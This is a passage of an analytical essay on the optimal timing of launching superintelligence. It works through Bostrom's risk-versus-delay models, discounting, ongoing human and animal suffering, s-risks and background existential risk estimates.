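A government can also launch later, once safety work has reduced the danger. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. It is easier to work with the equivalent continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so that after *t* years the risk is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Expected years of life then have two parts, the years people live while they wait and the years they gain if they survive until a successful launch:

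*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The best launch date is the one at which waiting a little longer gains as much as it loses. Let *p* be the risk at that moment. Waiting lowers it at the rate *rp*. But people die at the rate *m*<sub>0</sub>, and with probability 1 − *p* those people would have lived through the launch, so the loss is *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*). People also get to live the extra time itself, which adds a small term, *m*<sub>1</sub>, to the gains. Setting *rp* + *m*<sub>1</sub> equal to *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) and solving for *p* gives

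*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

The rule is to wait while the risk is above *p*\* and to launch when it reaches that level. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its current value each year. With *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, *p*\* is about 19 per cent, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 2 per cent a year, *p*\* is about 54 per cent, which is above the starting risk, so the rule is to launch immediately.

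Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of them:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

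The formula reproduces these figures, but another entry in his table looks like a mistake. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, he gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

Both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour launching advanced AI early, because fast progress soon removes the danger, while slow progress means people die waiting for very little improvement. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate or the starting risk is extremely high.

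In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, launching at once gives people an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910, although roughly a fifth of those alive at the start die before the launch. After about 28 years, *W(T)* falls below *B* and waiting is worse than launching at once, even though the risk is by then below 3 per cent. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore support a ten-year delay but reject a fifty-year one.

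The rule also ends the delay. Because it specifies a level of risk, if a government repeated the calculation every year, the remaining wait would get shorter instead of resetting to nine years. The hard part would be measuring the risk well enough to know when it had reached 19 per cent.

### Discounting, caution and the worst-off

Bostrom's result depends heavily on how much people value the later years of their lives. People often care less about benefits that are further away. If they discount later years by 3 per cent a year, a year of life some 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, and most of a 1,400-year life counts for almost nothing. In the model, this lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

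Discounting can also have the opposite effect. If life after a launch would be much better than life now, impatient people will want to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With 3 per cent discounting and 10 per cent yearly progress, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34 per cent. Someone who wants such a future above all else should care mainly about reaching it, and an early launch could prevent that.

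Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. To account for this risk aversion, Bostrom tries a curve, based on studies in health economics, on which each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times.

The next table adds these assumptions one by one, always starting from a risk of 50 per cent. The figures are from Bostrom.

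| Assumptions | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | none |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | none |
| Also, risk aversion | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When safety researchers make steady progress, the assumptions make little difference, and the best wait stays between about seven and eleven years. When progress is slow, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on the assumptions. If the risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, discounting alone lengthens the best wait to 142 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. People who discount that heavily are content with the lives they have and see little reason to risk them.

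With all the assumptions included, people in the 10 per cent case launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 per cent, which many advocates of caution would consider far too high. If safety work halves the risk every year, they launch at about 4 per cent, so the model leads to a high-risk launch mainly when safety work is slow. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" strategy comes from a version of the model in which the pace of safety work changes over time.

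The best date also differs from person to person. Under the basic rule, if the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. People whose lives are poor or painful have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from one. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

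Bostrom gives no figures for this adjustment, and its direction depends on what makes a person badly off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the strongest claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had. The best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue life after seventy, which now often brings illness and loneliness that the new medicine would remove. Even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of the patients over eighty in one hospital study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

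### What people care about besides their own years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that it is reckless for Bostrom's paper to consider only people now alive. Bostrom says openly that he leaves out future generations on purpose, but Haggstrom thinks this gives him deniability, because he can publish calculations that favour haste and then say they only show where one moral view leads. Another critic points out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a small chance of immortality, and that if they had lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

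Bostrom has answered that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories have delegates and none governs alone. This approach lets people act before philosophers have settled which theory is right, so it assumes that the resolution standard doesn't have to be met first. But the delegates who care about future generations could outvote the person-affecting view's delegate, who recommends an early launch.

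The model leaves out people who would be born during the delay. More than 100 million babies are born each year, and they too would get the new medicine if a later launch succeeded. A person-affecting view that also counts people who will exist whichever choice is made gives some reason to include them. It is unclear how to do so, because many of them would never be born if an early launch killed everyone.

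People now alive also care about more than how long they live. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but notes that grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so these wishes roughly cancel out. Few people hope for extinction, so the wish for humanity to survive is not offset in this way, and including it favours caution.

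Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the delay people would accept. Suppose they would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of those generations. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6. Someone with a purely person-affecting view would consider the extra decade a mistake, but someone who also gives weight to later generations might consider it a small sacrifice.

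The paper's defenders and critics disagree about how much people care about later generations. One defender notes that birth rates are falling around the world and that politicians mostly argue about people alive today. He also cites research by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Critics answer that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste with later centuries in mind. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to the next generation. This evidence suggests that most people give the future much less weight than they give their own families, but still enough to lengthen the wait.

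Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what the living want for themselves. He expects almost nobody would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the model could reply that people may be confused about their own interests, but acting on that belief would mean risking everyone's life for a benefit most of them had refused.

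He therefore asks for consent, which he says the paper never mentions. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. This resembles the strong public support that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. Such a condition would let the sick and the old vote for an early launch, but it would also let a majority impose the risk on everyone else.

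### Is 97 per cent a recommendation?

The 97 per cent figure has attracted the most criticism. It comes from the simplest version of the model, and Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has replied to critics that the figure means only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent if the model's assumptions hold, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out unequal benefits and the falling value of extra years, which is partly why he later built others.

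Critics sharpen the complaint by using Bostrom's observation that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would call the second option monstrous, and anyone who cares about future generations should consider the first even worse, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. The same comparison applies to the later models, which can recommend launching at a risk of 20 or 30 per cent.

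Bostrom answers that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to advance is not, even if the expected results are identical. Some people also object to outcomes in which a few live for centuries and the rest die, even when everyone began with the same chance.

Advocates of caution can also appeal to the distinction between killing and letting die, if killing is worse. A government that delays superintelligence lets people die of cancer and heart disease, while a company that launches it too early may kill people. One defender of the paper replies that the government would be actively blocking a cure, like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. We would blame the gunman for the patient's death. But the surgeon's operation does not endanger everyone else, as launching superintelligence might. Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction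 matters, and the simple count of deaths gives it no weight.

### Medicine without superintelligence

In the model, every death that superintelligence would have prevented counts against delay, so the case against delay weakens if ordinary medicine can prevent some of those deaths. Suppose doctors doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years without superintelligence. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. If doctors raised life expectancy to the full 1,400 years assumed with superintelligence, *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub> would be zero, and someone who did not discount later years would wait until the risk had practically disappeared.

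Bostrom argues that a foreseeable cure for ageing could change the best date to launch superintelligence even before the cure exists. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years. They would then face five years of ordinary risk and 45 years at about a tenth of it, which is less dangerous than ten years at today's risk. Even with a cure, people who expected a much better life after the launch, and who discounted the future, would still want superintelligence eventually.

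The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One critic finds this strange, since the paper models safety progress in detail and a good chance of longer lives without superintelligence would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom has replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that even a successful treatment might be too expensive to reach most of the world. But he thinks AI short of full superintelligence could speed up the research, which he counts as another reason to pause late instead of early.

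Global life expectancy at birth has risen from under 50 years in 1950 to about 73. Much of the gain came from saving children and young adults, and progress has slowed in the countries where people live longest. Doctors have made heart disease and many cancers less deadly, but nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing itself in humans. Ordinary medicine will therefore probably save many lives during a delay of several decades, even without superintelligence, but extending lives to 1,400 years would require something new.

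It is also uncertain how quickly superintelligence could provide these benefits. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A superintelligence might shorten this process but would probably not eliminate it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but even an exceptionally fast path to authorisation took until December.

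If a cure arrives ten years after advanced AI is launched, delaying the launch by a year still delays the cure by a year, so the harm from each year of delay stays about the same. But launching looks like a worse gamble, because many people who die during those ten years would have faced the risk of a catastrophe without living long enough to benefit.

A ban on superintelligence need not stop medical AI either. A government could permit systems that predict how proteins fold or search for drugs, and forbid only those that far exceed people at nearly everything. The more of the benefit these narrower systems can deliver, the fewer deaths the delay causes. Bostrom's argument is strongest if only a superintelligence could overcome ageing, and nobody knows whether that is true.

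### Waiting for safety and waiting for philosophy

The models assume that waiting makes a launch less likely to kill people, but philosophical work may not reduce that risk. Suppose a delay left the risk unchanged but taught people how to use superintelligence more wisely, so that life after the launch was better. About one person in forty would die during each year of waiting, so each year would have to make life afterwards about a further 2.5 per cent better to make up for those deaths. After ten years, life would have to be about 28 per cent better, and after the hundred years that Wei Dai thought philosophy would probably need, about twelve times as good.

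In the basic model, people who wait a century for a risk-free launch live about 150 more years on average, because most of them die before the launch. An immediate launch gives them a higher average unless it has at least an 89 per cent chance of killing everyone.

On a person-affecting view, this calculation also leaves out most of the errors philosophers hope to prevent. If humanity settles the galaxy with the wrong theory of population ethics, the victims are people who do not exist yet or never will. If it mistreats digital minds that it creates in 2150, those victims are not alive today either. Such mistakes could be enormous and still leave the expected welfare of today's population almost unchanged, whereas a flaw in the safety work would kill that population.

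Some philosophical errors would hurt people who are alive today. If a scanned copy of a brain is not the same person as the original, someone who destroys her body to become software has died. If people now living survive for another 1,400 years, they will live under whatever values get locked in. The long lives that make delay so harmful therefore also give someone with a person-affecting view some reason to care about the distant future.

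However, most of these questions can wait until after the launch if people can still correct the system, which safety researchers already want. Nobody has to be scanned until the question of identity is clearer, and people with centuries ahead of them have time to work on it. Someone who considers only people alive today can therefore support a pause of several years to make superintelligence safe and correctable, but has little reason to wait decades more for a theory of value.

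## Suffering that continues during a delay

Delaying superintelligence harms those who keep suffering in the meantime, as well as those who die. Bostrom lists widespread human and animal suffering, along with the daily deaths, among the harms of forgoing superintelligence, but his models leave out animals. Including them gives far larger numbers and a different kind of argument.

### How much suffering there is

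The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people living on less than $3 a day, about one in ten. A United Nations index instead measures hardships such as bad housing, hunger and missed schooling. By that measure, 1.2 billion people live in acute poverty, more than half of them children, according to The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). Many people appear in both counts, so the two should not be added together.

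Poverty is only a rough guide to suffering. A Lancet commission on pain relief gave a more direct estimate in 2017: more than 61 million people a year suffer seriously from illness or injury, most of them in poor and middle-income countries where doctors have little or no morphine.

People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, which live for about six weeks. The numbers for fish are only estimates, because fisheries report their catch by weight. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish are caught each year, and Mood and other colleagues estimate that roughly 80 to 170 billion farmed fish are killed.

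Wild animals are the disputed case. Roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects, mites and other arthropods live on land. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her young survive to breed. If newly hatched fish can suffer, then most cod lives may be short and bad. But nobody knows whether they can, and many people think humans should leave nature alone even if they do.

These totals count animals, and converting them into amounts of suffering requires a moral judgement that no experiment can settle. Farms hold roughly 27 billion chickens at any one time. If a chicken's suffering is given a hundredth of the weight of a person's, those chickens are equivalent to 270 million people, but at a ten-thousandth they are equivalent to only 2.7 million.

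### The argument from ongoing suffering

Advanced AI might end much of this suffering. It could make goods so cheap that nobody has to be poor, find non-addictive pain treatments, and design meat substitutes that cost less than chicken. If so, ten years spent on philosophy would mean another 800 billion land animals killed at the present rate and ten more years of poverty for hundreds of millions of people, all without their consent.

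The people and animals who would suffer during a delay have agreed to neither a delay nor a launch. Hens cannot consent to anything, and most of the world's poor have no say in what AI companies do. The appeal to consent therefore counts against both choices, and the remaining question is which one better serves their interests.

The argument about suffering works differently from the one about deaths. A sick person alive today might survive until a launch next year, but almost no chicken alive today will. An earlier launch would help chickens mainly by preventing miserable ones from hatching, and on a strict person-affecting view it is unclear whether this benefits anybody. But the argument depends only on the premise, which most people accept, that it is wrong to create a creature that will only suffer.

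Counting only suffering also changes the danger of launching. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch is terrible because it kills everyone. But if everyone died, human poverty and animal farming would end too, so the catastrophe would not count as a loss in terms of suffering alone. This is one reason few people care only about suffering. Still, anyone answering the argument on its own terms has to point instead to the danger that a launch could prolong suffering or create more of it.

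### Whose suffering the system would relieve

A superintelligence would relieve the suffering that its makers told it to relieve, or that it had come to care about. Almost everyone agrees that people in poverty or in pain matter morally, so including them raises no philosophical difficulty. Whether animals matter morally is one of the open questions, as philosophers' doubts about fish and flies in the 2020 survey showed.

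The World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 to economic growth in East and South Asia. Richer people generally eat more meat, and the number of land animals killed each year is now about ten times what it was in 1961. If a government asked a perfectly obedient system to give citizens what they want, the system might build better chicken farms. Ending poverty can conflict with reducing animal suffering unless somebody decides that the animals matter.

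The objector could reasonably reply that if AI made a substitute that tasted the same as chicken and cost half as much, most farms would close without anyone having settled the moral status of chickens. That could happen, although Italy, Florida and Alabama have already banned the sale of meat grown from cells, partly to protect farmers. But cheap substitutes wouldn't help wild animals. People would have to choose to help them, and an AI told to protect nature might instead add to wild animal suffering by carrying ecosystems, with their predators and parasites, to other planets.

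The question of whose interests count can also be a problem for advocates of caution. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual longtermist case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, not on impartial concern for well-being, since future AIs could have well-being too. Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence on behalf of all sentient beings should therefore explain how they weigh the interests of those AIs.

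### If the mistake lasts a million years

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses how superintelligence might cause or prevent suffering risks (s-risks), outcomes in which severe suffering occurs on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways they could arise: as a side effect of some large project, through deliberate cruelty by someone with great power, or through natural processes in which nobody intervenes. Factory farming is a small-scale example of a side effect, since hardly anyone who buys cheap eggs wants hens to suffer.

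Even if superintelligence multiplied nothing, it could lock in the suffering that exists now. Suppose a launch will either end today's suffering at once or fix it in place for another *L* years, and that a delay of *T* years lowers the chance of the bad outcome by *d*. The delay adds *T* years of suffering and removes an expected *d* × *L* years of it, so it does more good than harm when

*T* < *d* × *L*.

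If *L* is a million years and *d* is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, the limit is 1,000 years.

| Effect of the delay on the chance of a million more years of suffering | Longest delay worth having |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percentage point | 10,000 years |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 1,000 years |
| Falls by 0.001 points | 10 years |
| Falls by 0.0001 points | 1 year |
| Stays the same or rises | none |

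The 1,000 years is a ceiling. If researchers could achieve the whole reduction in five years, people should wait five years and then launch.

The argument depends on the claim that a delay would lower the chance of lock-in by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody can establish. Medical researchers can detect a difference of one in a thousand by following a very large number of patients, but the first superintelligence will be launched only once. A delay might even raise the chance of lock-in, because it might let a crueller government build superintelligence instead. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident that a delay would lower the chance by 0.1 points and 49 per cent confident that it would raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.002 points, which is enough to justify a delay of up to 20 years. At 50 per cent confidence, the expected reduction is zero and no delay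 is justified. People don't have, and are unlikely to get, evidence that could show whether 50 or 51 per cent is the right level of confidence.

An advocate of caution can fairly answer that ignoring the calculation amounts to setting *d* at zero, which is also a guess. A post on AI Impacts makes a similar point without numbers. Its author thinks care might be worth more than speed even without a risk of extinction, since the first systems shape later ones and different paths lead to different outcomes. This is a good reason to take lock-in seriously, but it does not help anyone choose between a delay of two years and one of two hundred.

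The same arithmetic counts against a permanent ban on superintelligence. If people found no other way to end poverty and factory farming, the ban would let today's suffering continue for as long as humanity lasts. The million-year example therefore supports a delay only if the delay eventually ends or people can relieve the suffering by other means.

### Relief without superintelligence

People have already relieved a good deal of this suffering. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, while the world's population grew by roughly half. Thirty-three countries have halved their rate of acute poverty in the past 15 years. Much of the remaining work needs no new science. According to the World Bank, raising the earnings of poor workers towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half. The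 Lancet commission calculated that meeting the unmet need for morphine would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices countries pay. A European Union law banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012.

Less powerful AI, which a ban could still permit, can help too. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) reports that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says this doesn't require large models or big data centres, because small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions can improve medical care, schools and advice to farmers. The obstacles he and his colleagues describe are mostly physical and political. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack a dependable internet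 connection.

The obvious reply is that people could have ended this suffering but haven't. The share of people in extreme poverty hasn't fallen since 2019. If the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. Daniel Gerszon Mahler, a senior economist at the World Bank, warns that another 600 million could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if countries stay on their present course. The UN index rose this year for the first time since 2010, although population growth explains much of the increase and only 13 of the 108 countries covered had new data. Pain relief doesn't require superintelligence, since cheap morphine has existed for generations, but there are still dying patients who have none.

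How much this rejoinder supports an early launch depends on why people have failed to relieve the suffering. A superintelligence could supply missing knowledge, such as how to treat many kinds of chronic pain. But if suffering continues because governments are at war or voters don't care, the effect of a superintelligence would depend on who controlled it and what they wanted. If it served those same governments and voters, it might leave their priorities unchanged.

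Waiting does not reliably improve those priorities. Philosophers have written a great deal about animals since Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, but they were still divided over eating meat in 2020, and the number of chickens killed kept rising. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* adds that people who work on AI governance have paid comparatively little attention to suffering, and a pause would not by itself change that.

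### What suffering-focused ethicists recommend

Suffering-focused ethics, as Knutsson and Vinding define it, gives foremost priority to reducing suffering, and usually to severe suffering over mere discomfort. Its best-known writers on AI are unsure about the pace of development, and some lean towards slowing down. They should be the first to call for faster development if today's suffering were a decisive reason for it.

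Brian Tomasik argued for slowing down in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. He thinks their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but less than they did over the centuries people actually had. He would also like society to become more humane before anyone develops conscious software, since companies might otherwise sell violent games whose enemies can really suffer.

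He himself raises the main objection, which is that conditions are fairly good now and might get worse if humanity waits too long, for example through a new cold war. He also warns against selective reflection, in which thoughtful people slow down while those chasing breakthroughs do not. The growth of factory farming is hard to reconcile with his view that history has moved almost steadily towards better institutions and norms.

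Tomasik is much less certain that human control of AI would reduce suffering. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he scores possible sources of suffering under a rogue AI and under one with human-inspired goals, using numbers he says are made up. The largest penalty for the human-inspired AI is −100, for simulations that people would value but that might contain terrible experiences. He subtracts another 15 because sadists might get computing power, and adds 50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has thought of yet. His first guess slightly favours human-inspired AI, with "huge error bars".

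He worries that an AI whose makers got its values almost right might fill the universe with simulated people but skimp on the details, so that many of them went mad. An AI with random goals would have no reason to create anything like a person. He thinks the risk may be greatest when safety research can bring an AI's goals close to human values but cannot yet keep humans in control. If he is right, a delay that got researchers only that far could make the worst outcomes more likely, and *d* would be negative. He still considers slow development, with repeated attempts to design ethical machines, crucial for safety.

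Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. He cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled general AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Much of the public case for a pause assumes that human control would obviously be far better. Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he expects other work to do more good, such as making the worst outcomes less likely whoever ends up in control.

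The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* is similarly cautious. It mentions the spread of systems like factory farming as a possible danger of advanced AI, but notes that a pause "raises difficult questions" and that even alignment work might backfire. It suggests studying neglected subjects such as artificial suffering, which people can do however fast AI develops. None of these writers recommends building superintelligence sooner to help beings who suffer now. They expect the future to contain far more minds than the present, so they worry more about whether a launch would turn out well or badly than about when it happens.

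## Other existential risks that build up during a delay

Even someone who sets aside today's deaths and suffering has a reason to worry about a long delay, because humanity might not survive it. In any year, a nuclear war or an engineered plague could do damage from which civilisation never recovers. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could lower the risk by helping governments avoid wars and countering new bioweapons. If he is right, a government that postpones superintelligence to avoid one existential risk exposes people to the others for longer.

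Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch of superintelligence. At 0.1 per cent a year, it adds up to about 1 per cent over a decade, 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Transition risk is the chance that the launch itself ends in catastrophe. Humanity runs it only once, so waiting doesn't add to it and may reduce it. A family living below an unstable dam faces a similar choice if the only way out is an icy mountain road. Each night at home adds to the danger from the dam, but the road gets safer as the ice melts.

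### When to launch if only survival counts

Binder published a minimalist model of this trade-off in 2021, and Bostrom cites it among earlier work on timing. The only aim in the model is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good future with superintelligence, which people can launch at any time. A successful launch permanently ends the background risk, and a failed one kills everyone.

Let *h* be the background risk per year, *p*<sub>0</sub> the transition risk today and *g* the relative rate at which safety work lowers it. After *t* years, humanity is still alive with probability e<sup>−*ht*</sup>, and the transition risk has fallen to *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*gt*</sup>. The overall chance of success is

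*P*(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*gt*</sup>).

Waiting a little longer lowers the transition risk at the rate *g* × *p*. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which would destroy a chance of success that now stands at 1 − *p*, so the loss is *h* × (1 − *p*). People should launch when the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting *gp* equal to *h*(1 − *p*) and solving for *p* gives

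*p*\* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

This has nearly the same form as Bostrom's rule for life expectancy, but with humanity's yearly chance of catastrophe in place of each person's yearly chance of dying. Humanity's chance is far smaller, so people who care only about humanity's survival should usually wait much longer.

Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, while the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. In the first year, waiting lowers the transition risk by about 0.4 percentage points, but other dangers reduce the chance of success by about 0.08 points. The yearly gain shrinks until it equals the loss after about 72 years, when the transition risk is 4.8 per cent. Waiting until then gives about an 89 per cent chance of success, compared with 80 per cent for an immediate launch. The next table keeps the starting risk at 20 per cent and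 varies the other assumptions.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 185 years | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 72 years | 89% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 20% | none | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 33% | none | 80% |

The exact launch date matters less than it seems from the table. In the 72-year case, the chance of success would be 86 per cent for a launch after 30 years and 88 per cent for one after a century.

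The model also implies a limit on how long a delay can be worthwhile. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving falls to 80 per cent after about 223 years. A longer delay would be worse than launching at once with a 20 per cent risk, even if it made the launch perfectly safe. If the risk of launching at once were 95 per cent, the limit would be about 3,000 years. A delay of ten thousand years could be better than launching at once with a 20 per cent risk only if the background risk were below about 1 in 45,000 a year.

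A government may not use humanity's figure for *h*. If it fears a nuclear attack, it might put its own chance of destruction at 1 per cent a year. If safety work lowers the transition risk by 10 per cent a year, that government would want to launch when the risk reached 9 per cent, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until it reached 1 per cent. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique lowered the risk from 12 per cent to 8, the government might launch immediately, whereas more careful developers would have kept working.

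### If philosophy makes no progress

In this model, a philosophical mistake can be part of the transition risk, because permanently locking in terrible values counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that, besides the 20 per cent risk in the 72-year case, a launch carries a separate 10 per cent chance of such a mistake, and that philosophers never reduce it. The overall chance of success drops from 89 per cent to about 80, but it drops by the same proportion for every launch date, so the best date doesn't change. Waiting longer for philosophy would only add background risk.

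If people are still waiting only for philosophy, and it makes no progress, *g* is zero and the best choice in the model is to launch at once. Waiting a century with the transition risk stuck at 20 per cent would lower the chance of success from 80 per cent to 72 per cent. This argument supports the objection to the resolution standard more directly than the count of deaths does, because it applies even to people who care only about humanity's long-term survival.

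But slow progress can be enough. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success whenever *g*, the yearly relative fall in transition risk, is greater than *h*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the background risk *h* is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk *p* is 20 per cent, *p* has to fall by only 0.4 per cent of its value in a year, to 19.92 per cent. If *p* is 50 per cent, a relative fall of 0.1 per cent is enough. Progress needn't be steady either. If philosophers learned nothing for 20 years and then halved a 20 per cent risk with the help of AI, the wait would have raised the chance of success from 80 per cent to 88, after allowing for the background risk.

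The advice to launch at any risk when nothing improves also depends on two questionable assumptions. The model gives no value to a future without superintelligence, so a thousand good years followed by extinction count the same as extinction tomorrow. It also assumes that only superintelligence can end the background risk. Suppose people could make the world safe without superintelligence, and that this world would be worth nine-tenths as much as one with a successful superintelligence. They should then refuse any launch with a risk above 10 per cent, even if that meant never launching.

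### How large the background risk is

These calculations all depend on *h*, and the best evidence about *h* concerns its smallest part, the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate this risk from how long humans have already survived. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has existed. They conclude that the true figure is almost certainly lower than that, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

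Survivorship bias could distort these limits, since a species that died out early would have nobody left to study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. This is because if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have short histories. The bias becomes severe only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

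If natural dangers were the only ones, waiting would add very little risk. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the best wait in the 72-year example would be almost 300 years. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can't guarantee the risk is this low for dangers our ancestors didn't face, like nuclear and biological weapons. People have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, which is far too short a record to rule out a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent.

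Most discussions of human-made dangers start from the personal estimates in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses many of them, and *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives his figures for pandemics. The yearly averages below follow from his estimates for the next hundred years.

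| Cause of existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other human-made dangers, such as lasting tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
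| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

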